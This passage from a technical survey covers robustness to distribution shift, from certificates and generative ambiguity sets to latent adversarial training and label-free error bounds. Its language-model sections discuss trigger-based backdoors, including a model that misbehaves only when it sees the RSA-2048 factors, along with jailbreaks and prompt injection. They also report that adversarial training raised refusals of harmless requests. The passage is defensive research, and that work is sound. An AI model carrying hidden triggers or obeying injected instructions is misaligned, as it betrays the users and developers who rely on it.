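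An attack can miss the worst code, so Wong and Kolter also computed certificates with randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise to the latent code many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no code within a certain radius can change that answer, except for a 0.1% chance of error in the estimate. At the highest noise level, certified accuracy was 39.4% at a radius of 3.9 and 0% at 10.2. The same classifier was 65.0% accurate on the three new corruptions, less accurate than the classifier trained on clean images.

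A second experiment used real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting. The task was to label the material at each pixel. Compared with training directly on the photographs, worst-case training raised accuracy under attack at the full radius from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy on the real lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%. At the full radius, the attack began to cast dark shadows that hid objects, so part of this drop may come from protecting against lighting that does not occur in the data.

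### Verifying a classifier over the set

Wu and colleagues replace the random sampling with a proof. They join the decoder and classifier into a single network with input u, then use a verification program to check whether any u within the radius changes the label.

Existing programs can handle ReLU units exactly because they consist of straight pieces, but the decoder's last layer uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Wu and colleagues first replace each curve with a region between two straight lines that contains it. If no perturbation changes the label in this enlarged problem, none does in the real network. If the program finds one that does, they test it on the real network. If the label doesn't change there, they tighten the region with a bent line that excludes the false counterexample and search again.

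They trained a separate generator for each kind of shift and tested 100 images that an ERM-trained classifier had labelled correctly. The table shows how many of the 100 they could certify at each radius.

| Dataset and shift | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
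| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The program stopped after 20 minutes, so an image without a certificate may still be safe. The radii cannot be compared across rows because each generator has its own latent space.

These counts imply a bound on error under shift. If a share c of the images has a certificate and a share q of the shifted images lies outside the perturbation sets of their originals, the classifier is wrong on at most (1 − c) + q of the shifted images. For fog, the bound is 36% plus q at a radius of 0.2 and 89% plus q at a radius of 0.5. A larger radius should reduce q, but at 0.5 the bound is at best barely below the 90% error rate of guessing among ten classes.

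Training on the generator's difficult images made certification easier. For sheared digits at a radius of 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 86.6% of the correctly classified images with this training, 73.8% with adversarial training on pixels, 62.4% with ERM and 37.0% with IRM. Accuracy on generated images did not predict these results well. Pixel training and IRM had similar accuracy (79.5% and 78.7%), but the certified share was about twice as high for pixel training. The best method was trained on the same kind of shift it was tested on, an advantage that a developer may not have.

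The classifiers were very small. Those for CIFAR-10 had two convolutional layers with three filters each, followed by a layer of 25 units. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet handle popular architectures. They also recommend that people inspect the generated images, because a certificate's relevance depends on the quality of the generator.

### When a formula describes the shift

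Some shifts need no learned generator. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) certifies accuracy under changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. Its colour shift has three parameters, θ, one each for the red, green and blue channels. It multiplies each channel by 2 to the power of its parameter, then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. Applying the shift with parameters θ₁ and then with θ₂ has the same effect as applying it once with θ₁ + θ₂.

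The distance between two images is the length of the shortest θ that turns one into the other, or infinity if no θ does. As in the earlier Wasserstein sets, examples with different labels are infinitely far apart. Let ε be the Wasserstein distance between P and Q computed with these distances.

Before classifying an image, the model applies a random colour shift from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If A(P) and A(Q) are the expected accuracies of this randomized model, then

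|A(P) − A(Q)| ≤ erf( ε / (2√2·σ) ),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1.

The proof compares the random versions of two images at distance d. The distributions of these versions mostly overlap if d is small relative to σ. The model's expected accuracy on the two images can differ by no more than the part that doesn't overlap, which is at most erf(d/(2√2·σ)). This function is concave in d, so averaging over a transport plan with average distance ε gives the bound.

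Doubling the red channel in every image gives an ε of at most 1. Accuracy could then fall by up to 47 percentage points with σ = 0.8, but by at most 4 with σ = 10. However, a larger σ removes more colour information, which can lower A(P). The bound contains no Lipschitz constant, so it works for large networks, and the model needs only one random shift per prediction.

Hue is a special case because it forms a circle. If the model rotates each image's hue by a uniformly random angle, an image and its hue-shifted version produce the same distribution of inputs, so the shift does not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues certify 87.9% accuracy under hue shifts of any size. A model that keeps one randomly chosen colour channel has a certified accuracy of 87.1% under any colour shift. Discarding colour information could reduce accuracy more in pathology, where dye colours help to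 distinguish parts of the tissue.

These transformations are covered with no reconstruction error β. But if the new scanner also blurs the images, no colour shift can reproduce them, so ε is infinite. A developer who knows that blur affects only 2% of the images can count those as errors and apply the bound to the rest, provided the rest differ from P only in colour. Kumar and colleagues leave shifts that have no simple formula, such as weather, to future work.

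### Limiting the worst case to what a generator can produce

The sets above change one image at a time. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, use a generative model to represent each distribution in a DRO ambiguity set. Their main version uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data by removing the noise in many small steps. They train it on data from P alone, without pairs.

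Let J(θ) be the model's loss when it uses parameters θ to reconstruct the training data from noisy versions. The ambiguity set contains the distribution P_θ of every model with J(θ) ≤ ε, where ε is now a limit on reconstruction loss. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the generator to raise the predictor's loss, with a penalty on J that grows whenever J exceeds ε.
2. Draw data from the generator and train the predictor on them.

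Wen and Yang prove that J bounds the divergence D(P‖P_θ), up to terms that do not depend on θ. This divergence can stay finite when the new distribution contains inputs that P lacks, unlike D(Q‖P), the divergence that the Kullback-Leibler balls bound.

But this divergence does little to keep the new inputs realistic. If half of P_θ is a copy of P and the other half is noise unlike anything in P, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the noise looks like. Realism therefore has to come from the generator's architecture and training.

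In their main experiment, Wen and Yang predicted carbon emissions per unit of electricity. They trained the predictors on Californian data from 2023 and 2024, and tested them on 14 other combinations of region and year, with regions including Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Method | Average | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
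| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Kullback-Leibler DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training with generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Wasserstein ball in a generator's latent space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Generative ambiguity set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

Unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiment, searching for the worst case helped much more than adding generated data alone. The size of the shift predicted the error poorly. The Queensland data from 2021 were farther from the training data in Wasserstein distance than those from 2023 (0.31 against 0.20), but the new method's error was lower on the 2021 data (0.0186 against 0.0509).

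A generator may be unable to produce the real shift. Wen and Yang show that if every possible deployment distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance Γ of some distribution in the set, this adds at most L·Γ to the worst-case risk. The argument is the same as for any Q just outside an ambiguity set. With L = 1.118, as in the tissue example, a Γ of 0.3 adds 0.34 to the bound. The developer cannot calculate Γ from the training data, because it depends on distributions that have not yet appeared.

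Halving the width of the diffusion model raised the average error from 0.0163 to 0.0178 and the worst error from 0.0509 to 0.0608. Choosing the limit ε meant balancing coverage of new data against conservatism. Wen and Yang chose 0.015, which gave the lowest average error on their validation datasets.

The highest loss found in training is also not a certificate. The convergence proof assumes that each search finds the best generator for the current penalty, and gradient-based training of a large diffusion model may not find it.

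### Coverage beyond the sampled shifts

A developer can test a learned perturbation set on image pairs that were not used to train the generator. If the set reproduces the shifted image to within β for all 300 randomly drawn new pairs, the developer can be 95% confident that it does so for at least 99% of pairs from the same source. The source might be one scanner or one range of fog densities, and the result does not extend to another scanner or to snow.

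Known transformations have a similar limitation. The colour certificate holds for any colour shift within its radius, but someone still has to show that the new scanner changes only the colour. A generative ambiguity set uses a generator trained only on P, so the evidence that the generator's variations resemble real shifts comes from the datasets used to tune and test the method.

For the tissue classifier, the relevant sample size is the number of scanners, since thousands of slides from one scanner show only one way in which scanners differ. If a finished perturbation set contains the images from five further scanners chosen at random, the developer can be 95% confident only that it will contain the images from at least about 55% of such scanners. This figure does not apply to a hospital that stains its slides differently.

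## Training language models on perturbed hidden states

A generator needs photographs of fog to learn fog from them, but some failures of language models occur on inputs that nobody can collect or write in advance. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an extreme example, in which a model could behave well on every input except one that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. The model could recognize the factors easily, because checking them takes a single multiplication, but anyone searching for the failure would first have to factor the number. If someone published the factors after deployment, the model could start to misbehave.

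A text's date is a more ordinary cue. A model trained on web text can often estimate when a text was written, and every text it processes in deployment may have been written after its training data.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

Hubinger develops Paul Christiano's proposal for relaxed adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary has to produce an input that makes the model fail, but here it only has to describe one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Training then penalizes the model if it would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does doing nothing useful.

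Christiano sets two conditions for this to work. The model must still find it fairly easy to behave acceptably under every permitted description, and if it fails under some description, the adversary must be able to find that description easily. Allowing more descriptions helps with the second condition but can violate the first. For example, no model could pass if the adversary were allowed to describe "inputs that would make this model cause a disaster". An ambiguity set that includes impossible distributions has the same problem.

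Hubinger therefore estimates the risk from each description by multiplying the probability that deployment produces a matching input by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on that input. Estimating the first probability requires a model of the deployment distribution, so the developer still needs outside knowledge of the shift. The second is hard to estimate because nobody can sample inputs that contain the unknown factors.

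If nothing shifts, the risk is easier to calculate. Suppose that the chance of unacceptable behaviour is the same at every step, and that all values of this chance are equally likely beforehand. After m training steps without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in n deployment steps is

n / (m + n + 1).

With a million training steps, the formula gives about 0.1% for a thousand deployment steps and 50% for a million. It doesn't hold for a model that responds to the date, because such a model's chance of failure changes after training.

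*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed using the model's hidden states for relaxed adversarial training. The adversary sees the hidden state that an input produces and changes it to raise the model's loss. Training then updates the model with that change held fixed. If some part of the hidden state records whether the factors of RSA-2048 are correct, the adversary could change that part directly, without factoring the number.

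### The training objective

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested this idea on image and language models. Let g be the part of the network up to a chosen layer and h everything after it. Latent adversarial training minimizes

Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( h(g(x_i) + δ_i), y_i ).

Ordinary adversarial training adds δ to the input instead.

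Because ε limits the perturbation of each example separately, an exact maximum would bound the average loss on any distribution whose hidden states lie within ε of matching training examples with the same correct outputs. The researchers search for δ by gradient ascent, which can miss the maximum and so doesn't guarantee this bound. The match also has to hold at every token position, because a perturbation changes the vectors at existing positions but does not add or remove any. A translated request usually has a different number of tokens from the original, so its hidden states fall outside the set of allowed perturbations however large ε is.

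Casper and colleagues want robustness to differences between development and deployment that the developer does not know in advance. These include new attacks, rare events and backdoors, which are hidden responses that someone has planted in a model to be set off by a particular trigger. They are not trying to stop an attacker who can edit hidden states. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested such edits in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. A language model trained this way was no better protected than the original against edits based on its own hidden states.

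Many perturbed hidden states match no real input. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the adversary can trigger failures that a search over inputs would miss. But using such states can also make training conservative. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues keep every perturbed value between the lowest and highest values in the current batch, although the combination of values can still be unnatural.

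### The first experiments

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each model and then trained it further on clean data. They compared perturbing hidden states with perturbing inputs and with adding random changes to hidden states. For text, they perturbed the token embeddings as inputs, because gradient ascent cannot adjust words directly. Each method produced models with different trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness, and the researchers summarized these trade-offs by the area under a curve.

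On ImageNet photographs, latent adversarial training improved this area 68% more than pixel training did when the models faced 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features of a photograph, which are closer to an ordinary shift. Pixel training left most of the saved models more vulnerable to the 18 kinds of attack than they had been before.

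The gains on text were smaller. For a classifier that recognizes descriptions of injuries, training on perturbed hidden states outperformed embedding training by 1.1% on attacks written by people and 1.0% on backdoors.

The third task used Llama-2 7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues trained it on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then tried to make it forget the undesirable text by training only on the desirable text. They did this with two datasets and planted the same backdoors in both. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than embedding training with one dataset and worse with the other. In some runs, further training strengthened the backdoors, whether the perturbations were random, in the embeddings or in the hidden states. A developer who didn't know about a backdoor would have no direct way to notice this.

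Results also depended on which layer Casper and colleagues perturbed. They chose it by comparing ordinary and robust performance across layers, but a developer can't make that comparison for a failure without examples of it. They found the method less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, and had no principled way to choose the radius ε or interpret its size. Adjusting the distance for each neuron's usual range of values made no clear difference.

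### Training against a known failure

A developer may know what a model must not do without knowing which inputs would make it do so. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use this knowledge to direct the perturbations. For each prompt x, they have a desired response y and an undesired one ỹ. The adversary chooses the perturbation that minimizes

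ℓ( h(g(x) + δ), ỹ ),

which makes the undesired response as likely as possible. Training then teaches the model to give the desired response y despite that perturbation. The adversary can alter only the positions that belong to the prompt. Perturbing several layers at once usually worked better than perturbing one, so the researchers settled on four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit.

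The researchers mainly tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Against the untreated Llama-3 8B, the most effective of six kinds of attack succeeded 48.8% of the time. The highest success rate fell to 14.3% after ordinary training to refuse harmful requests, and to 6.8% when the researchers also perturbed the embeddings and hidden states. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 63.9% after refusal training alone and 61.3% with the perturbations.

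This comparison does not separate the effect of perturbing hidden states from that of perturbing embeddings, but Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations alone on Llama-2 7B. Adding hidden-state perturbations gave the best average robustness. The combined method also needed about 36 times fewer GPU hours than a method that trains on attacks written in text. The researchers still manually found prompts that got past the defence in Llama-3.

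They also report that targeted training removed backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, using only a vague description of the unwanted response. They cite an earlier experiment in which ordinary adversarial training instead strengthened a backdoor that made a model behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

### A theorem linking embeddings to inputs

These experiments do not explain why a model trained on perturbed vectors should resist changes to words. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result for a much simpler model. The model receives N worked examples, each an input x_i with its answer y_i, followed by a new input x_q. It must predict the answer to x_q from the examples, without any change to its parameters. Each task has its own random weights w, the answers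 are y = w·x, and the inputs follow a normal distribution.

A matrix W first turns each input into an embedding. One layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism in transformers, then computes the prediction. During training, an adversary can move the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, a different adversary changes the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ each. The theorem bounds the average squared error under this second attack by a constant multiple of

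(1 + M·ρ²/N²) · Σ_i σ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus another constant. The σ_i are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

The first term falls as the training radius ε grows, even though the test attack perturbs inputs rather than embeddings. It is also lower when W stretches all directions about equally. The table gives the fraction for two invented matrices with two singular values each.

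| Singular values | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 257 | 15.1 | 1 |

The radius, like other distances between features, has no fixed unit. Doubling every singular value has the same effect on the fraction as halving ε.

To prove the theorem, Fu and Wang replace the worst-case training loss with a simpler upper bound and solve for the model that minimizes it. In the solution, ε² acts like a penalty on large weights, so a larger radius ε makes the prediction depend less on the examples. With W fixed and ε extremely large, the model predicts zero for every prompt, so its prediction is useless even though an attacker cannot change it.

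As ε grows, the first term of the bound disappears and the model's error approaches that of always answering zero. The bound must still hold, so the added constant must be at least as large as that error. At any radius, the bound therefore fails to guarantee that the model does better than always answering zero. The theorem does identify a way that training on embeddings can limit the effect of changed inputs, but a falling upper bound does not prove that the error falls.

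### From the theorem to a deployed model

Fu and Wang argue that their model resembles a language model because both compute embeddings by matrix multiplication. In a language model, the matrix multiplies a vector with a 1 in the current token's position and 0 everywhere else. Replacing any token with a different one moves this vector by √2, whether the two tokens are synonyms or opposites. The theorem's input distance ρ therefore does not measure how much the meaning changes.

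A deployed model also has many nonlinear layers and produces text instead of a single number. In the theorem, the test tasks and the original inputs come from the same distributions as in training. The attack is the only shift, so the result does not cover changes in the language or phrasing of prompts.

Fu and Wang's experiments on six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters show that embedding training can work against jailbreaks written in text. In Mistral 7B, it reduced the highest success rate among six attacks from 74.6% to 12.2%. But it also made the model much less useful. Mistral's answers to ordinary requests were judged better than a fixed reference model's 91.0% of the time before training and 15.8% afterwards. The experiments all used a radius of 0.05, so they do not test whether a larger radius improves robustness.

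Fu and Wang also tested a penalty that makes the singular values of the embedding matrix more equal. In Llama-2 7B, the penalty reduced the success of all six attacks with little loss of usefulness. In Vicuna 7B, all six attacks became more successful, while the share of better answers rose from 36.7% to 65.1%. These results are weak evidence about the singular values, because they also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1 when they added the penalty. Varying the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect.

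### Known prompts and the distribution of prompts

A model may withstand every small perturbation of its training prompts and still fail on a prompt unlike any of those it trained on. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarially trained models can refuse a complex optimized attack but comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense. They separate two sources of error. The search may miss the worst perturbation of a given prompt, or the training prompts may not represent the prompts people write.

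Most earlier work addresses the first error. Hu and colleagues also address the second by using a language model to write more varied harmful requests. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective against the model they were training. They then trained the model on the resulting 1,600 prompts while perturbing the embeddings.

Their theorem compares the average worst-case loss on real prompts, R_pop, with the average on generated prompts, R_diff. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

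|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε.

Here ε is a total variation distance rather than a radius. It is measured between the distributions of real and generated prompts that go with a given response, then averaged over harmful responses. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The highest and lowest losses differ by 2M, so moving a share ε can change the average loss by at most 2Mε.

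Suppose the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, so this difference is 1. If 30% of real harmful requests are in languages that the generator never uses, ε is at least 0.3. A model that fails on 10% of the generated prompts could then fail on 40% of the real ones.

Hu and colleagues assume that ε is small but do not measure it. In training, they also keep only the most effective prompts, which changes the distribution in a way the bound does not account for. Their loss is a difference between log probabilities, which is unbounded, so a finite M is not guaranteed to exist.

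In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the perturbation radius is infinite, and only the number of search steps limits the attack. An exact search with no limit on distance could turn the embeddings of any prompt into those of any other prompt with the same number of tokens. All prompts of the same length would then have the same worst case, so the choice of training prompts would matter only through their length. But when Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour instead of the 16 most effective, the model resisted only 39% of generated attacks, down from 78%. The search evidently stops short of the theoretical worst case, and how far it reaches depends on the number and size of its steps.

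### Which error matters in practice

Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours from a separate benchmark. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "generated prompts" attack uses the same method to generate prompts as their training. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered on XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

| Training | Generated prompts | Most successful of four other attacks | At least one of the five | Harmless requests answered |
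|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98 | 99 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 88 | 13 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Perturbed hidden states (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 94 | 15 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Perturbed embeddings and text attacks | 77 | 4 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 23 | 88 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Generated prompts with perturbed embeddings | 32 | 8 | 36 | 46.4 |

Perturbing embeddings or hidden states protected well against the four other attacks but hardly at all against the generated prompts. Training on generated prompts without perturbations had the opposite result. When the two were combined, at least one attack succeeded for 36% of behaviours, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. In Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model, the share was 18% for the combination and 75% for the same earlier method.

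The gain comes almost entirely from the attack that uses the same generator as the training data. On the other four attacks, the combination was about as good as earlier methods. As with the learned perturbation sets for images, success against a known generator is weaker evidence than success against shifts from another source. Hu and colleagues cite translation and the past tense as motivation, but their main tests include neither.

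More varied training prompts helped against new prompts from the same generator. Raising the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of attacks using these new prompts from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed at around 40%. All the adversarially trained versions of Llama-3 in the table refused more harmless requests than the original, a sign that this training makes models more cautious.

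### Comparison with training on text

If the failures arise from text, a developer can also train on text directly. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email. Their baseline trained Llama-3.1 8B on a fixed set of text injections. In six other versions, they added ten adjustable vectors to each injection and optimized the vectors for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection. The next table gives the success rate of fixed test injections and the accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, both in percent.

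| Training | Position of the vectors | Search steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.1 | 46.5 |
| Fixed text | – | – | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| Adjustable vectors | Spread out | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 |
| Adjustable vectors | Spread out | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 |
| Adjustable vectors | Between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 |
| Adjustable vectors | Between sentences | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| Adjustable vectors | At the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 |
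| Adjustable vectors | At the end | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 |

None of the six versions was more secure than the baseline. Searching for longer improved security but reduced accuracy, by more than 19 points in the worst case. One explanation is that learning to handle vectors that no text produces weakened the model's ordinary abilities, but the experiment does not test this.

The comparison covers one model, one loss function and one way of adding vectors, without a radius. It also uses only fixed injections, which the baseline resisted almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues do not report how the six versions performed against adaptive attacks, which adjust their wording to the model and against which the baseline failed in 84.6% to 95.1% of cases.

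The main method searched for harmful wordings in text during training, testing 240 candidates for each example. It also replaced the loss function, because the old one kept the model close to its insecure original. Together, these changes reduced the success rates of three adaptive attacks on the 8B model, all different from the one used in training, to between 7.0% and 12.3%. The search took a lot of compute, and training took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

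Some of this protection carried over to a different kind of task. Chen and colleagues reused the injections from that run to train Qwen3.6 27B on single instructions only, then tested it as an agent that uses tools over several steps. An adaptive attack succeeded in 8.8% of test cases, compared with 78.8% for a version trained on fixed injections with the old loss. Training on text improved robustness to a real distribution shift, even though nothing guaranteed that the training set covered agent tasks.

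## Bounding deployment error from unlabelled data

Before a model goes into use, its developer can only guess whether an ambiguity set covers Q. Once inputs arrive, the developer can compute their features and compare them with the training features. Labels usually take longer. For example, a hospital has the new scanner's images on the first day, but pathologists still have to read them. Awad and Atia used unlabelled inputs to choose a radius, assuming the labelling rule stays the same. Other bounds for this setting all make some other assumption about the missing labels.

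### A bound with one invisible term

The classic bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, and they refined it in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Fix the feature map g and a family H of possible heads, and let R be the error rate. Apart from sampling error, every head h in H satisfies

R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + d + λ.

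The divergence d measures how much the frequency with which two heads' predictions differ can change between P and Q. It is the largest difference between the frequency on P and the frequency on Q, over all pairs of heads in H. Some papers define the divergence as twice this number and halve it in the bound. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on P and Q that any single head in H can achieve.

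The proof compares h with the head h* that achieves λ. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d higher on Q than on P. On P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

The divergence depends only on the heads' predictions, so a developer can estimate it without labels. In the simplified tissue data, a head that uses only z1 and a head that uses only z2 disagree on 20% of the training images. With the scanner that makes all four feature combinations equally common, they disagree on 50%. No other pair's disagreement rate changes by more, so d = 0.30. The original classifier makes no errors on the training images. If z1 still determines the diagnosis, λ is zero and the bound on the classifier's error with the new scanner is 30%, although its actual error is zero.

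Now suppose the diagnosis follows z2 on the new images. The unlabelled features are the same, so d is unchanged. The best joint head now uses z2, which is wrong on 20% of the training images and none of the new ones, so λ = 0.20. The bound rises to 50%, which is the classifier's actual error. A developer without labels can't tell which of the two cases applies, so can't calculate λ.

A richer family H can lower λ but raises d. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) note in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that d is zero when H contains only heads that give every input the same answer. When H contains every possible function, d is the total variation distance. d can be very large for real networks. Grisi and colleagues found that a simple rule could identify the medical centre from a pathology network's features with at least 91% balanced accuracy. If the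 disagreement between two heads in H separated two centres that well, d would be at least 0.82 and the bound would be vacuous.

### When matching the features raises the error

The bound suggests training the feature map to make d small. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) do this with a second network that learns to tell training features from deployment features, while the feature map learns to make them indistinguishable. Zhao and colleagues built an example in which the two sets of features match exactly and a classifier with zero training error gets every deployment input wrong.

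Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have the label 1 above −0.5. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have the label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 labels all of these inputs correctly. If the feature map adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the deployment inputs, both sets of features fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so d is zero.

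But features above 0.5 now have the label 1 in training and 0 in deployment, and features below 0.5 have the reverse. Every head is wrong about each feature value in exactly one of the two distributions, so its two error rates add up to 100%. A head that is perfect on the training data is wrong on every deployment input. The bound still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1, which makes it vacuous. One rule labels the inputs from both distributions correctly, so the labelling rule changes only in feature space.

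Matching features also causes errors when class proportions differ. Suppose a feature map gave the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH the same distribution of features. Any head would predict pneumonia equally often at both hospitals. The true rates are 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so the head's two error rates must add up to at least 33%. With a 5% error at Mount Sinai, it would have an error of at least 28% at NIH, where always predicting "no pneumonia" is wrong only 1.2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on error when class proportions differ, and their experiments on real data agreed with it.

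Other work from the same period reached similar conclusions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns that matching can add an error that nobody can observe without labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a case where only the input distribution changes, so a rule based on the raw inputs works everywhere. Matching the features within each class nevertheless rules out every useful representation that would allow such a rule. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an empirical finding that the best joint error was much higher on DANN's features than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

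### What a representation must keep

If matching the distributions is the wrong goal for a feature map, *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) gives an exact alternative for an idealized case. It considers a collection of domains, such as hospitals, where the best prediction for a given input is the same in every domain. Each domain must also contain the same set of best predictions, so no class can be missing from any of them. A developer has unlimited labelled data from one domain and picks any head with the lowest possible risk there. The feature map's score is the highest risk any such head could have in another domain, averaged over pairs of domains.

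They prove that a representation is optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

- A single head can predict the label from the features as well as the best predictor can from the full inputs, across all domains.
- Every domain produces the same set of possible feature values, though not necessarily in the same proportions.

A head that minimizes risk in one domain makes the best prediction for every feature value that occurs there. If the same values occur in the next domain and have the same best predictions, the head is also optimal there. The head could predict anything for a value that never occurred in training.

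The simplified tissue data meet both conditions with the new scanner because all four combinations occur in training and z1 determines the diagnosis. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the sets of feature values match, but no head can predict both sets of labels. A rare tumour with the features of normal tissue violates the same condition.

Developers can use unlabelled data to detect that two sets of feature values differ, but they need labels to establish that one head works in both domains. The theorem also doesn't account for sampling error. A feature value that occurs once in a million training images counts as present, even if the developer's sample doesn't contain it.

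Ruan and colleagues also prove that a developer who knows nothing about the new domain cannot reliably do better than a representation that gives every input the same features. For every new domain where the chosen representation is better, there are many where it is worse. They suggest getting outside knowledge from image captions. A photograph and a sketch of a dog often have similar captions, so features that predict the caption tend to keep the object and drop the style. This helps only with labels that the captions preserve, so the caption "tissue sample" wouldn't help to find a tumour.

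### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error of one trained model instead of every head in a family. Their method, DIS², trains a second classifier, the critic c, on the model's features. The critic is linear and learns to agree with the model f on training data and disagree with it on deployment data. The disagreement discrepancy is

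Δ(f, c) = (disagreement on Q) − (disagreement on P).

If we replace the critic with the true labels y*, disagreement is simply error, so

R(f, Q) = R(f, P) + Δ(f, y*).

The developer cannot compute Δ(f, y*) without labels from Q, but can compute Δ(f, c). The method assumes that Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, c), meaning that the true labels do not make the model look worse than the critic does. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

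R(f, Q) ≤ R̂(f, P) + Δ̂(f, c) + √( (n_P + 4n_Q)·log(1/δ) / (2·n_P·n_Q) ).

The hats mark values measured on held-out samples of n_P training and n_Q deployment inputs.

Suppose a model has a 5% error on held-out training data, and the critic disagrees with it on 30% of deployment inputs and 2% of training inputs. With 10,000 samples of each kind and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.027. The bound is

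0.05 + (0.30 − 0.02) + 0.027 = 0.357,

or about 36%. Most of the last term comes from the training side. Doubling the deployment sample would reduce it only to 0.026, while doubling the training sample would reduce it to 0.021.

In the simplified tissue data, the strongest critic uses only z2. It disagrees with the original classifier on 20% of the training images and 50% of the new scanner's images, which gives a bound of 30% before accounting for sampling error. The Euclidean Wasserstein ball gave a bound of 77% for this scanner. DIS² also needs no radius, because the deployment images determine how large the shift is.

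The critic is a limited worst case because it must be linear and must mostly agree with the model on training data. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that real labels are not chosen to maximize the model's error, so some linear critic should usually disagree with the model on shifted data more than the true labels do. They also cite evidence, including the DARE experiments, that linear heads on ordinary features can remain accurate under shift.

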